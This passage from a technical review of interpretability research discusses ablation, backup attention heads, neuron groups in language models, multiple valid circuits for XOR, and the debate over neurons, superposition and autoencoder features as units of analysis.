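The drop in incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 shows that the added heads matter, but not that they are the backups. The method with the lowest value in the table, 0.18, has only one documented backup among its top eight heads. Heads with large effects can make the circuit respond by about the right amount without being the heads that normally take over. The circuit that Wang and colleagues documented scores 0.30, worse than both 0.24 and 0.18.

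Another test ablated the name movers together with either the method's eight heads or the documented backups. The resulting margins differed by an average of 0.99 per prompt, compared with 1.24 when eight random heads replaced the method's. This is only a modest improvement on chance, though Gong and colleagues call it a close match. The agreement was better for the full set of output probabilities.

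Removing any important heads might have produced the same ranking, so they also repeated the test with the wrong heads removed. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in network depth and in how much removing them damaged the model and changed its output. With these sets, the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

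There is also a risk of circularity, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name movers, which gives an advantage to a method that does the same. To check this, Gong and colleagues used only measurements from the intact model to choose five heads that attended to the right name and were built to copy it, but contributed little to the answer. Three of the five were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation found this group with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

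The results for other models are weaker. In eight of them, Gong and colleagues looked for heads that back up the ones used to continue a repeated sequence. Ablating the method's chosen heads along with the main ones did more damage than ablating random heads in all eight models, averaging about 6.7 times as much across model families. But choosing heads by an attribution score from the intact model worked just as well, with about 6.9 times the damage of random heads. The method's large advantage over attribution therefore comes from a single circuit in a small, old model, the only one with documented backups.

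### The main set must already be known

The most important limit of conditional co-ablation is that someone has to supply the main set. The set doesn't have to be complete, since the AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers. But adding heads that don't belong lowers the AUC, to 0.92 with one wrong head and 0.74 with four.

Single ablation would not have been a good way to find the name movers, because ablating each one removed only about 0.1 of the margin. Searching all sets of three heads is possible in GPT-2 small, which has about 487,000 such sets, but not in a much larger model. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using path patching, which keeps other heads from compensating. Gong and colleagues recovered the same three heads by examining the heads' attention patterns, tendency to copy names and direct contributions.

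Researchers can therefore find the main units by measuring what they contribute in a normal run, and then remove them to look for backups. This works well for name movers because they write the answer directly to the output. The method would be harder to apply to an early unit whose contribution passes through many later units, because there is no equally simple way to measure what it adds to the answer.

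### Testing every connection in a fly's visual system

Researchers could try to avoid these problems by testing every unit. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) did this for the connections in the artificial network that Lappalainen and colleagues built from the fly's connectome. The network represents about 45,000 neurons of 64 types and learned to estimate motion in films. It has about 1.5 million connections, but all connections from one cell type to another share a single adjustable strength. This leaves 604 connection classes, and Dhawan ablated each separately in ten trained versions of the network.

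Dhawan then kept only the classes with the largest effects and set the others to zero. The reduced network passed if it reproduced the full network's response to at least six of eight short clips of moving stripes. To count as a match, the direction of motion had to be within 45 degrees of the full network's, and the response had to be between half and twice the normal size.

The median number of classes needed was 320, more than half the total. Since this ranking used the true effect of each ablation, errors in estimating those effects can't explain the result. A common gradient-based method also needed a median of 320, and another needed all 604. Dhawan also built sets step by step, adding whichever class helped most, but none of these sets passed with up to 60 classes in any of the ten networks.

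This could mean that the computation needs hundreds of connection classes. But there could also be a small circuit that a ranking of single effects fails to find. Motion signals have to pass through several stages, so a set containing most of the strongest connections may still lack one link in every path. A connection with several alternatives will rank low, yet the network will need either that connection or one of its alternatives once everything else is removed.

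Another of Dhawan's experiments shows that step-by-step searches can miss small sets. Dhawan dropped the eight clips and tested only whether at least six of eight types of motion-sensitive neuron kept roughly their normal preference for one direction. Adding connection classes one at a time failed in all ten networks, even after 60 additions. In six of the networks, Dhawan then started with larger sets that passed and removed classes until no set could lose another class and still pass. This left only 13 to 31 classes beyond a shared core of 184.

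These sets were smaller than the search's limit, but the search had not found them. Its score was the number of neuron types that passed, so a connection that helped only in combination with others would not have raised the score when added alone. The test was also fairly lenient. When Dhawan also required the responses to be close to their normal size, only two of the six larger sets still passed.

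Dhawan found much smaller circuits by replacing each unwanted connection's signal with its average over the same clip, instead of setting the connection to zero, but most of these circuits were not real. Searches found passing sets in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connection classes. Only three of the 16 contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the network's output. The averages still carried information about which clip was playing, so the supposedly ablated connections were supplying the answer.

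The results also varied between networks with the same wiring and training task. Dhawan silenced T4 and T5 neurons, which are central to motion detection in flies, in all 50 trained versions. Of these, 40 then reproduced at most two of the eight clips, but two versions still reproduced six. Some of the damage may have occurred because these neurons also feed the final stage that reads out the motion. Still, testing every connection in one trained network would not show which connections another one depends on.

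### Does a model rely on a dormant backup?

An overdetermined outcome has several causes that are all active at once. Philosophers distinguish this from preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome while another would have produced it if the first had failed. If one person throws a stone through a window while a second person stands by with another stone, only the first person broke the window, even though it would have broken without their throw.

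By this reasoning, the model does not rely on a dormant backup. An account of how the model produced "Mary" would become a list of possible mechanisms if it included every unit that could have compensated for another.

The other answer is that the model does rely on the backup, because it needs the backup to complete the sentence whenever the main heads fail. Wang and colleagues define a complete circuit as one that contains all the units used to perform the task. Read literally, this definition would exclude a unit that the intact model never uses, but a circuit without the backups fails their test for completeness. This second meaning of "rely" is also useful to anyone who has to predict what will happen when part of the model changes.

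The backups in GPT-2 small don't fit either description perfectly. They contributed 0.57 to the margin even with the name movers working, so they were already partly active. Their gradual response also suggests that they could do more on prompts where the name movers are weak, even without ablation. If so, the intact model would rely on them in the ordinary sense for some sentences and hardly at all for others. Comparing the two groups' contributions on each prompt could settle this, but averages over prompts can't.

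## If ablating a group changes the answer, is that group the mechanism?

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with single ablations by removing a whole group of units together. But a change in the model's answer doesn't prove that the group is the mechanism that produces the answer. The answer can also change when most of the group is unnecessary, or when the group has nothing to do with the content of the question.

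### Eighteen neurons and *The Lion King*

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay arguing that most individual neurons in language models have a readable meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* notes that he presents this as a working hypothesis. In one of his examples, the language model Qwen3-32B is given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, and correctly answers "Scar", the villain.

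Goodfire used an attribution graph, a map of which parts of the model influenced which others in producing one answer, to pick out 18 "Lion King" neurons. Yavuz (2026) reports in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that without these neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero's name, and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead left that probability at 0.91.

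This shows that the 18 neurons matter for the riddle, and that removing 18 random neurons from those layers would not have had the same effect. But the answer could still have changed because of general damage to the model, since removing 18 random neurons disturbs it far less than removing 18 influential ones. A stricter control, like Gong and colleagues' test with the wrong heads, would remove neurons that matter as much to the model but have no connection with the film.

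The new answer is also weaker evidence than it seems. The riddle takes two steps, and Simba is the intermediate result that leads to Scar. Yavuz found that when small models fail two-step questions, they typically give the intermediate result. For example, they answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. If Qwen3-32B tends to make the same mistake, anything that weakens the second step could make it answer "Simba", even if the 18 neurons represent nothing about Scar.

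The public write-up doesn't report how Goodfire chose the size of the group, what value replaced the neurons' activity, or what smaller parts of the group do. Yavuz treats these as open questions and points out that the essay's broader argument doesn't depend on this example. The example also isn't isolated, since Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

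According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, because it could play a different role in combination with another neuron.

### A group that passes the usual checks

Yavuz couldn't test the 18 neurons because Qwen3-32B didn't fit in the available memory. Two studies of smaller models used groups of 12 neurons instead. Twelve neurons have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, which is few enough to test them all, while 18 have 262,144. Each group contained the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six ranked by a gradient-based estimate. The interventions changed the neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

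Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, A and B. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the right letter and the wrong one by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero left it almost unchanged. The effect of zeroing neurons together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The same subsets of neurons had the largest effects when Yavuz reworded the questions, and zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

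Yavuz then replaced the 12 values with the same neurons' values on other capital questions. The margin hardly changed, even when the other question had the opposite letter as its answer. The neurons' activity was nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12 between questions. They are a real example of the unit described earlier, whose activity is 10 on every sentence. The model depends on their usual level of activity, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular question.

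A constant signal can't determine which letter the model should choose, because the right letter changes from question to question. The 12 neurons probably strengthen a preference that other parts of the model have already computed. If so, they are not the mechanism for recalling capitals, even though they beat a random control and their effect carries over to new questions. Of the checks, only replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions exposed this problem.

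### Turning Scar into Simba with fewer neurons

The other study was closer to Goodfire's example. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, including "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and tried them on three models from different families. The models answered nearly all of the single steps correctly but only about half of the combined questions. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions that the model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1 over the intermediate answer. For the Lion King question, this is the margin of Scar over Simba.

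Yavuz patched neurons with their values from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") instead of removing them. The answer flips if the margin falls below zero.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
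| Median size of the smallest set that flips the answer (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with two flipping sets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping the answer never required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest set that flipped it had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. The models' generated text mostly agreed with the flips, though some changes were smaller than the one from "Scar" to "Simba". When asked which country contains the city where the Beatles formed, Qwen3-1.7B answered "England" before patching and "Liverpool, England" after, which Yavuz counted as starting with the intermediate answer.

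These groups were more specific to their questions than the group for capitals. They lowered the margin by a median of 152% to 189% on their own question, depending on the model, but by only 9% to 18% on other questions. Patching the neurons with values from a different two-step question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, about half as much as the matching values did. The results varied widely between questions, but they suggest that much of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from information about Simba.

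### Do separate sets mean separate mechanisms?

Two non-overlapping sets of neurons can each flip the answer when ablated, even if the model has no backup mechanism. Finding two such sets therefore doesn't show that one is the main mechanism and the other a backup.

Suppose that patching any one of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, and that these effects add. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group splits into three non-overlapping sets that each flip it. If the margin is 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The neurons have the same effects in both cases, and only the starting margin differs.

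Yavuz's results are consistent with this explanation. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects. Separate flipping sets also appeared in 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This comparison is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for one model. The questions with large margins may also differ in other ways.

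A set of components that can change an answer can't necessarily produce it. If ablating either of two sets destroys an answer, the model needs both, as with two stages in series. If patching either set changes the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", each can supply enough evidence for "Simba", but this doesn't show that either could have produced "Scar". To find alternative ways of producing the right answer, a researcher has to test whether each set is sufficient for it.

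Yavuz worked alone and calls the results pilot-scale estimates. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 32 billion in Goodfire's example. Each selected group was compared with only one random group, and the selection favoured neurons with strong effects of their own, so it may have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the separate flipping sets from the margin and did not check them by generating text. The four small sets that Yavuz did check that way for the Lion King question all contained the same two neurons.

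### Groups found in ten million prompts

Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested whether groups of neurons could preserve an answer as well as change it. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Feucht and colleagues found the 28 arithmetic neurons. They looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together, then worked out what those neurons do, rather than choosing a behaviour in advance.

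Shilov and colleagues started with ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they used attribution to estimate the effect of every MLP neuron at the last position on the model's top prediction, then listed the five neurons with the highest scores in each layer. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then divided the linked neurons into groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

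The scores are a useful but imperfect filter. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons of layer 18 on addition prompts, the top 40 included only 17 of the 28 arithmetic neurons. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons.

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on about ten million further prompts. They compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after each ablation using the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, a divergence of 0.7 that it fell to 50%, and a divergence of 5 that it fell below 1%. A community had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same set of layers:

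| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in those layers | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

The 17 "always on" neurons each ranked in the top five of their layer on more than a fifth of prompts. Without the third test, a community could pass the sufficiency test in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction.

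"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because the attention heads keep working, as do the MLPs outside the tested layers. A community that passes can stand in for the other MLP neurons in those few layers, but it can't produce the prediction by itself.

### Six neurons for "an"

One of these communities makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It has six neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without these neurons it is "crucial".

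Shilov and colleagues tested how often the model depends on this community using 8,000 prompts ending in "an", without first checking whether the community passed the tests on them. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons changed most predictions very little. When they kept the six and ablated the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, except four that are always on, the median divergence was only 0.053.

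Ablating all the MLP neurons in the six layers except the four caused median damage of 3.15, less than ablating the six alone did. The other neurons in these layers may therefore push the model towards the wrong words when the six are ablated and can't counteract them.

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the community on 100 prompts where it had passed the tests. Throughout, they kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers ablated, except those that are always on.

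| Members of the community still working | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Ablating these neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Ablating either the layer 5 or the layer 14 neuron alone raises the divergence by at most 0.01, but ablating both raises it by 0.59. Ablating the layer 12 neuron as well brings it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which the neurons make unequal contributions to the same outcome and can partly replace one another.

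Unlike Yavuz's flipping sets, these subsets show alternative ways to preserve an answer. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 can do nearly everything the community does, and those in layers 5 and 12 can do most of it. But this is redundancy in a model that has already lost nearly all its other MLP neurons in the six layers. In the intact model, those other neurons could provide more alternatives or make the loss of a community member more damaging.

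The search found the community even though none of its members is individually essential, probably because it ranked neurons within each layer and then looked for neurons that kept appearing together. A member only had to score higher than nearly all the other neurons in its layer, so it didn't need a large effect of its own.

Another community behaves very differently. Its seven neurons, spread over four layers, help the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. In one example, the model should repeat the file name Delta.exe. The intact model predicts "Delta" with near certainty, but without the community it predicts "location". In the same kind of subset experiment, ablating a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

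Both communities passed the same three tests, but one can lose any single member and still work, while the other fails without one particular neuron. We therefore learn little about a group's members from knowing that the whole group is necessary. Only tests within the group can show how the work is divided among them.

### What one prompt in ten means

Shilov and colleagues found that at least one of their communities could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts. A single community covered at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least 12 layers on 3.3%. Communities of no more than 16 neurons still covered at least one layer on about 6.7% of prompts.

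They compared this with a baseline in a separate run that used one million prompts to find the communities. For the baseline, they shuffled the neurons among communities within each layer, keeping the size of every community and how often each neuron appeared. The shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones in the same run. This is good evidence that the search finds groups that belong together. But random groups also sometimes pass all three tests, as expected given how many combinations of communities and layers they tried, so one pass on one prompt is weak evidence about that particular group. The community for "an" is much better supported, because its full version passed on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

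Even on a covered prompt, the community accounts only for what the MLPs contribute in the layers tested, and those may be a small part of the model. Most of the communities also have fairly simple functions. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify them, and it labelled 42.3% as completing common phrases and 19.5% as lowering the probability of particular words. Communities for retrieving facts, copying names and calculating covered only 2.9% of the explained prompts. The labels may be inaccurate, but they suggest that the Lion King riddle isn't typical of what these communities do.

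The remaining 90% of prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, but the search could also have missed a small group. It examined only the last position in each prompt, although in "2+5=" some neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions. At each setting, the clustering algorithm placed every neuron in only one community, which could split up groups that share a neuron. Behaviours that are rare in the prompts are also harder to find. For these reasons, Shilov and colleagues do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups could explain.

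### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There is more than one way to compute XOR from simpler gates:

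(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both methods give the right output for every input, but their intermediate steps are different. A researcher who wants to explain the network has to find out which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network and ran each one with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

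They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate methods for computing XOR and searching for neurons that could implement the steps. A match was perfect if changing an intermediate value in the method always had the same effect on the output as the corresponding change to the neurons. They found 159 perfect matches in the same trained network, including some for each method, so both methods passed this intervention test.

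These totals exaggerate the number of real rivals. The circuit search didn't require every part to be necessary, so adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs (though the data contained small random variations of them), so different circuits can easily agree. But the 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they include two different methods.

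Choosing the smallest circuit would reduce the number of explanations, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is a good rule, because it would reject an entirely different explanation merely for needing one more neuron. Simplicity also did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Does the problem carry over to large models?

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers in these experiments from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each can be attached to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. Language models have far more parts where alternative circuits could exist.

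But language models also learn far more tasks, which may have the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A network with many tasks may have less spare capacity for duplicates. But they tried at most six gates and found no significant change after the fourth, so we can't be confident that the trend extends to language models.

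A circuit for XOR only has to output a 0 or a 1 to count as reproducing the original network's behaviour. Shilov and colleagues hold language models to a stricter standard by comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which should rule out many circuits that only get the top answer right.

Direct evidence from large models shows that the choice of units is often not unique. The community for "an" contains several subsets that preserve the prediction about equally well. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. The circuits were all small and faithful, and in one of them no single connection was indispensable.

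It is less clear whether large models also have conflicting explanations of the method they use. The six neurons for "an" all appear to do the same job, so the choice of which to list barely changes the explanation. This is a much milder problem than finding two different methods for XOR in one network. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears with size should show why.

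### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also set out a pragmatic reply to their own findings. An explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, even if another explanation works equally well. They give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

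This is a strong reply to the concern about which neurons belong to a group. "These two neurons are enough to keep the prediction" is almost exactly true of the neurons in layers 5 and 14, and it would remain true if another pair worked equally well. Claims that different pairs are enough conflict only if one of them rules out all other neurons. Goodfire's demonstration is useful in the same way, because it lets researchers change the answer to a riddle whether or not other groups would also work.

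The alternatives do matter to someone who wants to remove an ability, just as backup units do. Deleting only the neuron in layer 14 would probably not stop the model from following the rule for "an", even though that is the most effective single neuron.

The reply is weaker when an intervention works through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this. One group of researchers warned that some interventions may activate dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents how the model works. Another group answered that such an explanation still allows prediction and control. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but not if the aim is to learn how the model reaches an answer on its own. Patching 12 neurons could turn "Scar" into "Simba" even if the model doesn't normally use those neurons to get from Simba to Scar.

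## Does the choice of unit decide whether a code looks local or distributed?

Goodfire's 18 neurons, the 12 in each of Yavuz's groups and the six for "an" are all MLP neurons. Researchers could divide the same activity into other units, such as the entries of the MLP's output or SAE features, and get very different counts.

### Four units and two sets of axes

The activity of four units at one moment is a list of four numbers, or a point in a four-dimensional space. A basis is a set of axes for describing such points. The obvious basis gives each unit its own axis, but any four perpendicular directions can describe the same points.

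A network could represent four concepts in four units, with each concept as an activity of 1 along its own direction. If each direction matches a single unit, concept A produces the activity 1, 0, 0, 0. If the directions are rotated, A can instead produce 0.5 in every unit. Its overall strength is still 1, because 4 × 0.5² = 1. A later layer can read that strength by multiplying each unit's activity by 0.5 and adding the results. Ablating one unit by setting its activity to zero then lowers the sum from 1 to 0.75.

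| | A lies along one unit's axis | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of units 1 to 4 when A is present | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Strength of A after ablating unit 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Strength of A after ablating unit 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Effect of ablating one unit chosen at random | Removes all of A one time in four, otherwise nothing | Always removes a quarter of A |

A researcher who sampled only one unit of the first network would probably find no trace of A, but would have a one-in-four chance of finding a unit that carries the whole concept. In the rotated network, every unit would show the same modest effect. The average effect is a quarter in both networks, so the researcher would have to measure how much the effects vary between units to distinguish the networks.

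Ablating a unit in the rotated network also disturbs the other concepts. Their directions could be (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). If only A is present and unit 1 is set to zero, the later layer computes −0.25 for each of the other three concepts instead of 0.

The two networks still give the same output for every input if the later layer's weights rotate along with the activity. Whatever the axes, A occupies a single direction, and subtracting the activity along that direction removes A completely without affecting the other concepts. But a single unit represents A only in the first network.

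### Why MLP neurons are a natural choice

A rotation makes a difference unless the next step is linear. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each entry of its hidden vector separately, so the axes matter.

A function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the entries 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates 0 and 1.41. The function leaves both unchanged, so turning the axes back gives 1 and −1 again. The result therefore depends on which axes the function is applied to. Axes that the network's design singles out in this way are called a privileged basis.

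Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, argue that a privileged basis makes neurons more likely to be individually meaningful. They see no such reason to expect meaningful individual entries in the residual stream, the vector that the layers share. But a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron has only one meaning.

A code that is local in an MLP's neurons can look distributed in the MLP's output. Each neuron has a fixed output direction, and its activity determines how much of that direction the MLP adds to the shared list. If a neuron's output direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), activating that neuron alone makes all four outputs active.

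### More concepts than neurons

Rotating the axes back would give each of the four concepts its own unit again. No rotation can give every concept its own unit when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, a condition researchers call superposition.

For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair of neurons with a strength of 0.71. Every neuron then responds to three concepts, which may be unrelated. When only the concept for neurons 1 and 2 is present, a later layer reads it at full strength. It reads the four concepts that share one of those neurons at half strength and the remaining concept at zero, so a threshold of 0.75 would identify the right concept.

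The scheme fails when too many concepts are present at once. If the concept coded by neurons 1 and 2 appears together with the concept coded by neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active and all six concepts read as fully present. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe such neurons as widespread in large language models and a fundamental challenge for interpreting neurons. Polysemanticity can come from superposition, but it can also occur without it, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two in its title. Each unit in the rotated network responds to four concepts, even though the network has enough dimensions to give each concept its own unit.

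Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition with probes that could use only a few neurons. They tested more than 100 features of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many neurons each responded to many unrelated word sequences, and small groups of these neurons together represented compound words like "social security". The middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as whether the text was Python code. The models' weights also suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers used much more superposition than the rest.

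These probes don't show whether the models use the features. Gurnee and colleagues also say that they couldn't conclusively establish that any neuron has only one meaning. They have the same difficulty as the researchers who recorded the Aniston neuron, since no sample of text covers everything a neuron might respond to.

### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Because of superposition, many researchers expected circuits made of neurons to be large and circuits made of SAE features to be much smaller. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

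Arora and colleagues used four kinds of unfinished sentence. The simplest was "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". Another put a second noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". Each sentence was paired with one whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse, and so needed the other verb form. For each kind, they used 300 pairs to choose the units and another 40 to test the circuit.

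They ranked the units by attribution and kept those with the highest scores. To test a circuit, they set the other units of the same kind to their average values. They repeated this with different kinds of unit, including MLP neurons, MLP outputs and SAE features.

Arora and colleagues compared two attribution methods. One of them, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activity in steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original. It averages the slope of the margin over these steps and multiplies the result by the total change in activity. They used ten steps, each requiring a backward pass through the network.

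The other method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones that match them on the current input, partly by holding the attention patterns fixed. It also corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its slope gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves these scores so they add up to 6. Arora and colleagues used this simplified model only to choose units, then tested the circuits in the original model.

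With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, though a neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts twice toward the 200.

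The earlier belief that neuron circuits aren't sparse was therefore partly a result of how researchers had measured them. Previous studies had treated the MLP's outputs as neurons when comparing neurons with SAE features. As the example of the output direction shows, this can make one neuron's effect look spread across many units. Most of these studies had also used integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues got similar results for MLP neurons and outputs in two Gemma-2 models, where neurons again came close to SAE features.

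But a small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has a single meaning. In the example with six concepts, each neuron helps represent three concepts, even though each concept needs only two neurons. Llama's 200 neurons could similarly take part in many tasks besides grammar. Gurnee and colleagues also recorded neurons just after the nonlinearity, where Arora and colleagues recommend measuring, so their evidence for superposition doesn't depend on the earlier mistake.

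The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 connections, and had to keep about a tenth of these to reach a faithfulness above 80%. Explaining how the neurons work together may therefore be much harder than listing them.

### What autoencoders leave out

An SAE can separate concepts in superposition because it can have more features than there are neurons. An ideal SAE for the six concepts would have six features, one for each pair of neurons. The same activity would then look local when described by features and distributed when described by neurons.

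Real autoencoders reproduce the activity only approximately:

activity = sum of the active features + error

The error is whatever the features don't account for. It varies from input to input, and later layers normally receive it too. A circuit made only of features leaves the error out, so it may omit something the model uses.

Marks and colleagues' autoencoders left 1–15% of the variance in activity unexplained. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical error was between 10% and 39% of the typical variation in activity. These figures date from 2024 and apply to particular autoencoders. The unexplained share depends on the layer, how many features the autoencoder has, and how many it uses at once.

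Even an accurate figure for unexplained variance wouldn't show how much the error matters to the model. Suppose the activity varies independently along two directions, p with a variance of 99 and q with a variance of 1. An autoencoder that reproduces p perfectly and misses q leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained. But if the next layer computes p + 10q, then q contributes a variance of 100 to the result, slightly more than p does. Replacing the activity with the reconstruction and measuring the change in the model's output would reveal this loss.

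Researchers can keep the error by treating it as an extra unit. Arora and colleagues followed Marks and colleagues in adding it to a circuit whenever its attribution score was high enough. This makes the comparison with neurons fairer to the SAE, but part of a circuit's high faithfulness can then come from a unit that nobody can interpret.

A circuit of MLP neurons also leaves things out, but the missing parts of the MLPs are other neurons, which researchers can test individually. Together, a layer's neurons account exactly for what its MLP computes from each input. They don't account for what the attention heads do, so someone who rejects learned features still needs other units there.

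How an autoencoder is trained also affects how many features a concept appears to occupy. For instance, one broad feature may split into several narrower ones. In another problem, called absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words beginning with "a" might not activate on "apple" because a feature for that word already encodes its first letter. Ablating the general feature would then have no effect on "apple", even if the model uses the word's first letter.

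### The case for neurons and the case for learned features

The case for learned features begins with polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to many unrelated things, its activity doesn't reveal which of them is present. In 2023, Anthropic introduced features that are each a combination of neurons, and claimed to have found "better units of analysis than individual neurons" (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th October 2023*). Superposition gives this position a strong theoretical basis, since each concept can't have its own neuron if there are more concepts than neurons.

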